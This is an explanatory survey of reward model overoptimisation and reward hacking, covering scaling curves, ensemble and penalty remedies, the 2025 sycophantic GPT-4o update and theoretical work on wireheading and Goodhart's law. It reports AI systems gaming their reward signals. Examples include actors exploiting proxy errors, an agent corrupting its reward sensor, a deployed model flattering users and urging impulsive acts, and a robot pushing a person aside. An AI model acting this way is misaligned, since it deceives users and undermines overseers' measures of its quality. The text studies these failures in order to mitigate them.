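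New feedback moves the reward model towards the annotator's judgement, which may differ from the goal. In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators penalised the character's death, although the game's score does not, and this was partly why training on their comparisons failed. Annotators also favoured clips in which the actor seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This trapped actors in repetitive, unproductive behaviour instead of encouraging exploration.

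### The overoptimisation curves

Atari games have a built-in score, but a chat assistant's answers do not. To measure their true quality throughout training, researchers would have to pay people for a very large number of judgements. In their 2022 study of overoptimisation, Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised an actor's answers for the proxy's score and checked the results with the gold model.

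Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised actor and its starting point. If the gold score starts at 0, it follows one of two curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Roughly, a determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and b determines how much the proxy's errors lower it. Both values depend on the method and the proxy.

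The best-of-n curve has a slope of a − 2b·d, so it peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak score is 1, at d = 2, which takes about 150 candidate answers. The score would return to 0 at d = 4, which would take about 24 million candidates.

The reinforcement-learning curve has slope a − b − b·log d, so it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b·exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to 0 when d is 7.4.

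As the proxy grew, b fell smoothly. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly changed, so the score peaked later and higher with larger proxies. In the example, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak to d = 4.5 and raises the score there to 1.79. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

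More data also raised the gold score, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Training a proxy on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training it on the same comparisons four times made no difference. An actor with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. The gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger actor did not exploit the proxy sooner.

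The KL penalty acted like early stopping, but it also raised the proxy score that an actor reached at a given KL distance. The gold score did not rise with it, so the gap between the two widened. KL distance is a poor measure for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning moves the actor much further than best-of-n does for the same improvement.

One riddle from the experiments, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates the proxy's errors. Of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Of 100 answers, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold model gave it −0.34. Of 30,000 answers, the proxy scored a description of a pothole highest, at 0.95, and the gold model gave it 0.55. Scores on single questions are much more erratic than the averages in the curves. The gold model also scored the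 pothole above the sponge, so its scores are imperfect too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any gap between the labels and what people want.

Random noise in the proxy would normally make the gold score rise more slowly, not fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to distribution shift. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping.

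*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the actor on comparisons without a separate reward model, and that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too. The paper used judgements by OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found a simpler rule for the amount of data: the peak gold score rose in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. On that curve, about the first 10,000 comparisons produce half of the total gain. The trend held less exactly when a third of the labels were wrong.

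Their theory implies that the allowed KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They tested best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train an actor by reinforcement learning. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted the results almost equally well.

### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores may cancel some of them. Christiano and colleagues had already averaged several models' scores, but *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that a single model's large overestimate can still dominate an average. Suppose three models score a bad answer 1, 1 and 7 and all score a good answer 2. The average favours the bad answer by 3 to 2. Worst-case optimisation uses only the lowest score, so the good answer wins by 2 to 1. A third method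 subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. The bad answer's scores have a variance of 8, so with a multiplier of 0.25 its combined score falls to 1, while the good answer's stays at 2.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

combined score = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

Here E averages over the possible scores r, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The result approaches the plain average when β is very large and the lowest score when β is close to 0. In between, it is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β. At β = 1, the bad answer gets 1.4, which is lower than the good answer's score. A designer who averages the scores therefore assumes that disagreement among the models hardly matters.

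None of these rules helps when all the models make the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent several kinds of exploitation, because all their members made similar errors. Ensembles did better when their members differed from the start of pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, than when they differed only in the final stage. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows formally that adding members removes independent errors but not shared bias.

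Because disagreement is almost unrelated to quality on ordinary answers, Bukharin and colleagues warn that penalising it throughout training may simply add noise.

### Collecting new labels in rounds

Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate how much fresh labels would help. If designers retrain the reward model k times and the actor covers an equal share of the distance d in each round, the gold score should rise by b·d·log k. A second round would add 0.69b·d, and a fourth only 0.29b·d. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round.

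*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of relabelling, again with a gold model in place of people. After one round, the actor's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds the score stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

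The best approach was to train each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restart the actor from its original version each time. Actors that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation. When the reward models had 70 million parameters, averaging those from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, but with 160 million it worked nearly as well as pooling all the comparisons. These models are tiny by 2026 standards, so further rounds could stop helping at quite a different point for a commercial assistant.

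### Tougher reward models and changing penalties

Another approach is to look for a reward model's errors before the actor finds them. Bukharin and colleagues used adversarial training to do this, which delayed overoptimisation. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that actors trained on adversarially trained reward models beat those trained on the ordinary version and tended to stay closer to their starting point. The most heavily trained reward model predicted ordinary preferences less accurately than the original but still produced better actors.

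Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, search for errors during the actor's training. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads 32 of the actor's answers and their reward scores, looking for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can then add one new penalty to a list. Another language model checks every answer against the list, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward. A penalty drops off the list when it no longer applies to any sampled answer.

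The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to counselling patients and writing short stories. They used outside benchmarks to estimate true quality.

| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
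| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while quality fell. By the end, about 60 per cent of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither pattern does much harm in a single answer, so both are hard to detect with a reward model that scores one answer at a time.

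The penalties improved the best results and reduced the later decline, but did not stop it. Their success also depends on a language model recognising the bad habits. When Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the behaviours they had found, the actor still exploited it. This is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' results, because a reward model trained on one set of faults can still have others, and finding them may take more rounds.

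### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. The company believed these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

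A change in weights can have this effect even if every signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 and a flattering one 0, while user ratings score them 0 and 1.5. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest answer gets 0.8 and the flattering one 0.3. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer gets 0.75 and the honest one 0.5. These figures are invented, as OpenAI did not publish its weights.

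OpenAI's checks before the release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the problem, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

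The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward signal because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people tend to approve of flattery, a more flattering model will do well both in training and in the trial. The expert testers judged the model more independently, although their concerns were mostly about tone and style.

It is unclear from this case how much the user ratings contributed, because OpenAI made several changes at once and did not publish a separate test of each. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

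It is also unclear whether this was the kind of overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, in which the actor exploits a proxy's errors in predicting the judge's judgements. If users give flattering answers more thumbs-ups, an evaluator that predicted those ratings perfectly would still reward flattery. A larger reward model or more ratings of the same kind would not fix that. OpenAI would need a different measure of what is good for users, such as what they think of the advice some weeks later.

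## What has been proved about maximising an imperfect evaluator, from 2016

Gao and colleagues' curves describe the particular reward models they trained, while a theorem can cover every evaluator of a given kind if the theorem's assumptions hold. Since 2016, researchers have proved a series of results about when maximising an imperfect evaluator does harm, and a few about how to do it safely.

### Reward as evidence

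In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) looked for a way to remove the incentive for wireheading. Their example is a chess program that receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but could set its sensor to report 1 whatever happens on the board. A program that maximises reward would do so.

Their alternative, value reinforcement learning, treats the reward as evidence about a hidden utility function, which gives the true value of each state of the world. The agent starts with a probability for each possible utility function and updates these probabilities when it receives a reward. It then aims for states that probably have a high true value.

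This change is not enough, because the agent can still tamper with the evidence. Suppose the chess program can either reach a neutral position or lose, and it considers two utility functions. Both assign 0 to the neutral position. The first has a probability of two thirds and assigns −1 to losing, while the second assigns 1 to losing. If the program loses and sets its sensor to 1, only the second function fits the evidence, so the program will conclude that losing is good. It can predict this in advance, so it assigns a value of 1 to losing and setting the sensor to 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position.

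Everitt and Hutter therefore add a constraint. The agent can predict its reward in a given state either from its model of the world, including the sensor, or from its beliefs about the utility function. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state that could result. With the sensor stuck at 1, the world model predicts a certain reward of 1, but the program's beliefs about utility give that reward a probability of only one third, so the constraint rules the action out. Losing with an accurate sensor has a value of ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so the program prefers the neutral position.

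They proved that, under this constraint, the value of an action depends only on the states it leads to and on the agent's present beliefs about utility, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with its sensor. In a small simulation, an ordinary reward-maximiser always chose to corrupt its sensor, while under most settings the constrained agent was left only with actions that did not corrupt it.

The designers don't have to list the possible forms of tampering, but they must ensure that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is honest and that at least one action passes the test. The agent could still corrupt its sensor by accident, and if its initial beliefs give the true utility function a probability of zero, it can't learn that function from any reward. The proof also covers only a single action followed by a single reward. Everitt and Hutter (2018) later analysed agents that act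 over many steps and may alter their own reward functions, in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*.

### Proxies that leave something out

An accurate signal can still omit part of what the designers value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled a world with limited resources and several valued attributes, only some of which the proxy covers. In one example, the designers of a content recommender care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100.

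Suppose the four scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, none can fall below 0, and the proxy counts only the first two, revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources evenly from the last two attributes to the first two, true utility rises from 16 to 20, when all four scores are 5, and then falls. The proxy peaks when revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two scores are 0. True utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

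Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If that minimum is low enough, the final state can be arbitrarily bad. This second result requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is roughly true when every attribute has diminishing returns. The theorem also assumes that the system never stops optimising.

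They examined two remedies. The first is for the system to keep the omitted attributes constant. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the system has to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The second is for people to keep updating the proxy so that it always covers the attributes that bring the most benefit for the resources used. In the example, the proxy should cover revenue and engagement until all four scores reach 5, and then the system should stop. Updating the proxy works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

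*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that reward hacking is inevitable whenever an evaluation has fewer dimensions than the true objective. It builds on economists' proofs that workers shift their effort towards the tasks their employers can measure. But such a shift is not always harmful, and in the recommender example it was an improvement until the scores reached 5.

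A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding something in addition to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for an intermediate step can keep an agent from ever pursuing the goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, but the agent must then wait 10,000 time steps before it can try again, so its average reward is 0.01 per time step. If the proxy also gives 0.05 per time step for holding the tool that the task requires, an agent that maximises its average reward will hold the tool forever instead of pursuing the goal.

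### When a proxy can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether any proxy is safe no matter how an actor optimises it. By their definition, a proxy is hackable if some policy scores higher than another under the proxy but lower under the true reward.

The paper's first example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores a worse set of rooms above a better one, even though it leaves out the kitchen.

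That safety disappears if the robot can vary how often it cleans each room. Cleaning only the attic every day scores 1 on both measures. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic every other day scores 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward. Total reward is a weighted sum of how often the actor does each thing in each state. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an actor can adjust these frequencies slightly in every direction, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives all policies the same value. This still holds when only policies close to the best on the proxy are considered.

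According to an earlier theorem, a useful unhackable proxy exists for every finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem needs one more condition, which fails, for example, when there are only two policies. In that case, a proxy that ranks one policy above the other either matches the true ranking or reverses it, so no useful simplification is possible.

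The same paper proves a similar impossibility result for world models. If an actor can vary its behaviour freely, a learned model that does not rank all policies correctly will, except in trivial cases, rank some policy above one that is better in reality. World models are harder to make safe than rewards, since even limiting the actor to a finite list of policies does not guarantee that a safe imperfect model exists. The paper also derives a "safe horizon" within which a model meets a weaker standard of safety, which supports keeping imagined trajectories short, as the Dreamer agents do.

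Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, because a single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable. For example, a proxy for washing dishes is hackable if some policy leaves the dishes dirty but solves climate change, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover that policy. The theorem shows that some policies are ranked wrongly, but not that training will lead the actor to them.

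### Why true reward rises and then falls

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues studied how the true reward changes as an agent optimises a proxy reward more strongly. They trained agents in small simulated worlds with randomly chosen pairs of true and proxy rewards. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell as optimisation became stronger.

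The explanation is geometric. The frequencies with which an actor can take each action in each state form a region with flat walls, and each reward increases in its own fixed direction within that region. As the actor is trained to increase the proxy reward, its frequencies move in a straight line until they reach a wall, then along the wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

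For example, a robot has an hour to deliver and scan parcels. Each delivery takes 20 minutes and each scan takes 10, and there are four parcels to scan. The proxy gives one point for each delivery and each scan, but only deliveries count towards the true reward. If the robot starts idle, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to increase both activities equally, until two deliveries and two scans fill the hour. After that, it can raise the proxy only by replacing deliveries with scans, at two scans per delivery. It replaces one delivery before it runs out of parcels to scan, and ends with one delivery and four scans. The proxy has gone from 0 to 4 to 5, and the true reward from 0 to 2 to 1.

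Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping before the true reward starts to fall. It requires the designers to know an upper limit θ on the angle between the two reward directions. The actor stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. In the parcel example, the angle is 45 degrees, and setting θ to that value gives a threshold of 1. The gain is 1.41 on the first stretch and 0.45 on the second, so the robot stops at two deliveries. If the designers had wrongly set θ to 15 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.37 and the robot would have continued.

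With a correct limit, the rule prevented the fall in every experiment. However, it stops as soon as any reward within the permitted angle would begin to fall, even if the true reward would still rise. The average loss of true reward was between 10 and 44 per cent, depending on the environment. The rule therefore suits tasks in which a fall would be much worse than a missed gain.

### Rare, enormous errors

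Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined whether a KL penalty can make up for errors in a reward model. They treated the proxy reward as an output's true usefulness plus an error. Whether the penalty can compensate depends largely on the error's tail, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

Suppose that, under the reference model, the error is at least t with probability 1/t². An error of a million or more then has a probability of one in a trillion. If the actor produces such outputs 1 per cent of the time, the proxy rises by at least about 10,000. The KL cost is:

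0.01 × log(0.01 / 10⁻¹²) + 0.99 × log(0.99) ≈ 0.22

Usefulness has not improved, because the actor selected these outputs only for their errors. More extreme outputs raise the proxy even more per unit of KL divergence. If the actor produces errors of at least 10¹² once in a million outputs, the proxy rises by about a million with a KL divergence of only 0.00004.

Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed error, meaning one whose large values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy score and an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference model, yet are no more useful than that model. Increasing the penalty weight β doesn't exclude these policies. Training may still not find them, since the penalised objective can be equally high for policies that move far from the reference model and are genuinely useful.

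Light-tailed errors behave very differently from heavy-tailed ones. If the error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.22 can raise its average by at most 0.66. If usefulness follows the same distribution and is independent of the error, the policy that maximises the proxy at that divergence raises each by about 0.47, so half of the proxy's gain is a gain in usefulness. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper bound, then usefulness grows without limit as the penalty shrinks.

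Whether the proxy's error is independent of usefulness matters as much as the tails. Suppose that usefulness is normally distributed and the proxy is exact for unusually good or bad outputs, but makes large, light-tailed errors on ordinary ones. These errors average zero, so the proxy is right on average at every level of usefulness. But the highest scores still go mostly to ordinary outputs, so selecting for ever higher scores leaves average usefulness within the ordinary range instead of raising it without limit.

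El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), proved that the tail of the distribution of the error, the gap between goal and measure, determines whether extreme optimisation is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extended the framework to errors that are not independent of the goal. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the results suggest that optimisation remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error.

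### Low average error, high regret

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on test data, but they care about regret, the difference in true value between the best policy and the actor's policy. Fluri and colleagues showed in 2024 that a reward model with low average error can still produce a policy with high regret.

For example, a reference model gives a harmful answer, worth 0, once in 10,000 times, and all its other answers are worth 1. The reward model scores the other answers correctly but scores the harmful one 10. Its average error over the reference model's answers is just 0.001, but an actor that maximises the score always gives the harmful answer, the worst possible outcome. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the actor gives it about 45 per cent of the time, and with β = 2, about 0.9 per cent.

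In a problem like this one, with a single choice of answer, regret can't exceed the average error divided by the probability of the rarest answer in the test data, so a low enough error guarantees low regret. But if the rarest answer has a probability of one in 10,000, the average error must be below 0.00001 to guarantee a regret below 0.1. A language model can write so many different answers that the required error would be far too small to achieve.

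Best-of-n selection has the same problem, since its regret can grow with the square root of n when the reward model's average error is fixed, according to a result cited in *Privacy Without Regret* (2026). The paper analyses a method that adds random noise to the selection, originally to protect the privacy of the reward model's training data. If the errors are normally distributed, the average overrating of the selected answer approaches a limit as n grows, equal to the variance of the errors divided by the scale of the noise. With a variance of 1 and a noise scale of 2, the limit is 0.5. But the noise also makes the method less reliable at picking high-scoring answers.

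*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers improves on best-of-n. The proof uses a simplified setting that the paper says does not represent real language models.

Choosing carefully which answers to check can also reduce regret. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies how to use a limited number of true labels to correct a proxy before optimising it. Its bound on regret depends on which answers are labelled. In the example above, checking 100 ordinary answers would have only a 1 per cent chance of including the harmful one. If the designers instead checked answers from an actor trained with β = 1, nearly half would be harmful, and they could correct the score immediately.

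### Guarantees relative to a reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) replaced Skalse and colleagues' strict standard with one that real proxies can meet. They require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, r, over the behaviour of a reference policy. They call the proxy hackable if optimising it produces less true reward than the reference policy does.

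They proved a lower limit on the actor's true improvement:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of its own reward under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the actor has moved from that policy, and it grows much faster than the KL divergence when the actor adopts behaviour that used to be rare. Suppose the actor now adopts some behaviour half of the time. If the behaviour's share under the reference policy was 1 per cent, the KL divergence is 1.61 and χ² is about 24. If its share was 0.01 per cent, the KL divergence is still only 3.9, but χ² is about 2,500.

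With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.375. With a proxy gain of 0.5, the lower bound is negative, so the theorem does not guarantee an improvement. When the bound is positive, designers can verify that the new policy is an improvement without measuring its true reward. The theorem does not cover the earlier example in which an error of at least t has probability 1/t², because such errors have infinite variance.

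The divergence must compare how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there. Comparing only the actions they choose in each state can miss the problem. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an actor that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in several simulations. The table shows the true reward each method achieved with its best penalty weight, where higher is better.

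| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on choices | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chat answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The χ² penalty made the largest difference in glucose control, where the usual KL penalty failed to improve on the reference policy. For chat answers, where each prompt gets a single reply, the two penalties did almost equally well. A larger reward model supplied the "true" reward in the chat test, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

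Later work builds on this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy with feedback can produce a proxy that is not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the actor against all rewards sufficiently correlated with the true one, instead of a single proxy.

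### Which assumptions hold in real training

Light tails seem a reasonable assumption for some reward models. Kwa and colleagues used Starling, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores were approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually high. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35. But they could search only a tiny fraction of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

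The errors are probably not independent of usefulness. If they were independent and light-tailed, the theorem would predict no overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that features which earn undeserved reward also make answers worse, though they can't rule out heavy tails in Gao and colleagues' reward models.

The limits that the guarantees require are harder to check. Designers can estimate the correlation r by having experts judge a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, but the estimate will be too high if the sample misses a rare but serious error. Karwowski and colleagues' angle is harder to estimate, because it compares the two rewards across everything the actor could do. They suggest estimating it from expert judgements or from the amount of training data, but if the estimate is too low, the actor may lose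 as much as it would have without the rule.

Value reinforcement learning requires the most unusual kind of agent, one with separate, readable predictions about its sensor and about what is valuable. An actor trained in the usual way to raise a score has no explicit predictions of either kind, so designers have nothing to apply the constraint to.

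## Built-in drives with a learned critic: proposals from 2021

Some researchers have proposed complete agents that keep their predictions about the world separate from their evaluations of it. A few fixed drives, comparable to hunger and pain, determine what is good or bad for the agent. A critic learns to predict how strongly the drives will respond, so the agent can evaluate a plan before carrying it out. In 1995 Barto described animal motivation in a similar way, but the newer proposals are for machines that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Such a machine could pursue a badly chosen drive very effectively. Nobody has built one this way yet, so the evidence comes mainly from smaller systems, brains and argument.

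### LeCun's architecture

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, described an agent of this kind while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. It has six modules:

- The perception module turns sensor readings into an estimate of the current state, s.
- The world model predicts the states that would follow from a sequence of actions.
- The cost module gives each state a single number, the agent's "discomfort".
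- The actor proposes actions and searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost.
- The short-term memory stores states and their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the current task.

The cost has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The designers fix the intrinsic cost (IC) in advance. For a robot, it might include terms for overloaded joints, dangerous heat and low battery charge. LeCun also suggests social terms, which would make the agent find people's praise pleasant and their pain unpleasant. The trainable critic (TC) predicts future values of the intrinsic cost.

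For example, a warehouse robot with a low battery has to reach a charger. Low charge costs 3 for every step until it gets there, and a step beside the furnace costs another 10. The short route passes the furnace and reaches the charger on the second step. The long route avoids the furnace and takes four steps. The world model looks two steps ahead, and for simplicity the critic's forecast counts only at the last imagined state. The robot then makes its decision as follows:

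1. The perception module estimates the robot's position and charge.
2. The actor proposes the short route.
3. The world model predicts that the robot will be beside the furnace after one step and at the charger after two.
4. The cost module gives these states 13 and 0. The critic predicts no further discomfort, so the total is 13.
5. The actor tries the long route. Its first two steps cost 3 each, and the critic predicts another 3 before the robot reaches the charger. The total is 9, so the actor prefers this route.
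6. The robot takes the first step of the long route and plans again from its new position.
7. The memory stores the states and costs.

When actions are continuous, like a steering angle, the actor can follow the gradient of the cost back through the world model, as Schmidhuber's controller did in 1990.

The critic trains on the stored records. It learns to predict discomfort at some later time from a past state by reducing the squared difference between its prediction and the recorded value. The memory can also contain states that the world model simulated, so the critic may pick up the world model's errors.

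Planning at every step is slow, so the agent can train a reactive policy to copy the actions that planning produced, then use that policy for familiar tasks without running the world model.

### The case for a fixed cost and guardrails

LeCun argues that the intrinsic cost must be immutable so that the agent's behaviour doesn't collapse or drift in a bad direction. If training could change every part of the cost, the easiest way to reduce discomfort would be to make the cost module output zero for everything. Samuel's fixed term for piece advantage prevented a similar collapse.

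LeCun also believes an objective is more robust than a list of programmed behaviours. If boxes block the robot's usual route, a programmed sequence of turns fails, but a planner can look for another way to the charger.

The fixed part can include prohibitions as well as drives. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists the "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" among the possible sources of discomfort. LeCun has since called such terms guardrails. The agent checks a plan against them before acting, so it can reject a harmful plan without trying it.

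But a guardrail that adds a cost discourages violations without ruling them out. Suppose pushing a person aside has a cost of 100. If the robot expects to wait behind that person for 34 steps at a cost of 3 each, pushing has the lower total cost. The configurator also sets the weight of each term in the intrinsic cost, and if it halved the weight on pushing, a wait of 17 steps would be enough. The reactive policy leaves another gap because it acts without computing the cost of what will happen next.

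Designers could make the guardrail stricter by rejecting every plan that the world model predicts will violate it, and by preventing the configurator from changing it. The guardrail would then be only as reliable as the agent's ability to recognise a person and predict a collision. It would work best for things a sensor measures directly, such as the force on a joint, and less well for things no sensor measures, such as whether a person is in pain.

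### AMI Labs by December 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now works on world models at his own company, AMI Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he explained the decision in July 2026 by calling large language models a dead end.

In 2026, LeCun and his colleagues published work on the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the type of world model he proposed in 2022, which predicts an abstract description of the next state instead of every detail. According to Tech Times, preprints from LeCun's circle in late May gave a proof in support of JEPA's training target but showed that current models are brittle. NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes another project with LeCun, in which a world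 model adapts while planning if, for example, an object is lighter than expected.

AMI Labs has released less about its products. In September, its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

The JEPA and NYU projects concern the world model. Better predictions would make the planner more capable and its guardrails more accurate, but they would not determine which drives the intrinsic cost should contain.

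### Thought assessors and the steering system

Starting in 2021, Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, developed a similar account of the human brain, which he set out in his 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*. He divides the brain into a part that learns during life and a part whose wiring the genes largely determine. The learning part includes the cortex, which builds a world model and proposes thoughts, including plans. It also includes many "thought assessors", each learning to predict one innate reaction, such as salivation or disgust. The innate part, which Byrnes calls the steering subsystem, is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It produces those reactions and decides whether a thought is worth pursuing.

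Here is how a hungry person might decide to eat some leftover curry:

1. The cortex proposes the thought of eating the curry in the fridge.
2. One assessor predicts salivation, another predicts very little disgust, and another predicts that the thought is good overall.
3. The steering system combines these predictions with signals from the body that indicate hunger. It approves the thought, so the person walks to the fridge and begins to salivate.
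4. The curry turns out to be sour. The taste reaches the steering system directly and triggers disgust, whatever the assessor predicted.
5. The reaction then corrects the assessor. If it had predicted disgust of 0.1, the real reaction was 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5, the next prediction will be 0.5.

Until the first bite, the steering system had no direct evidence about the taste, so it had to rely on the assessors. The critic in LeCun's robot plays the same role by estimating costs further ahead than the world model has predicted.

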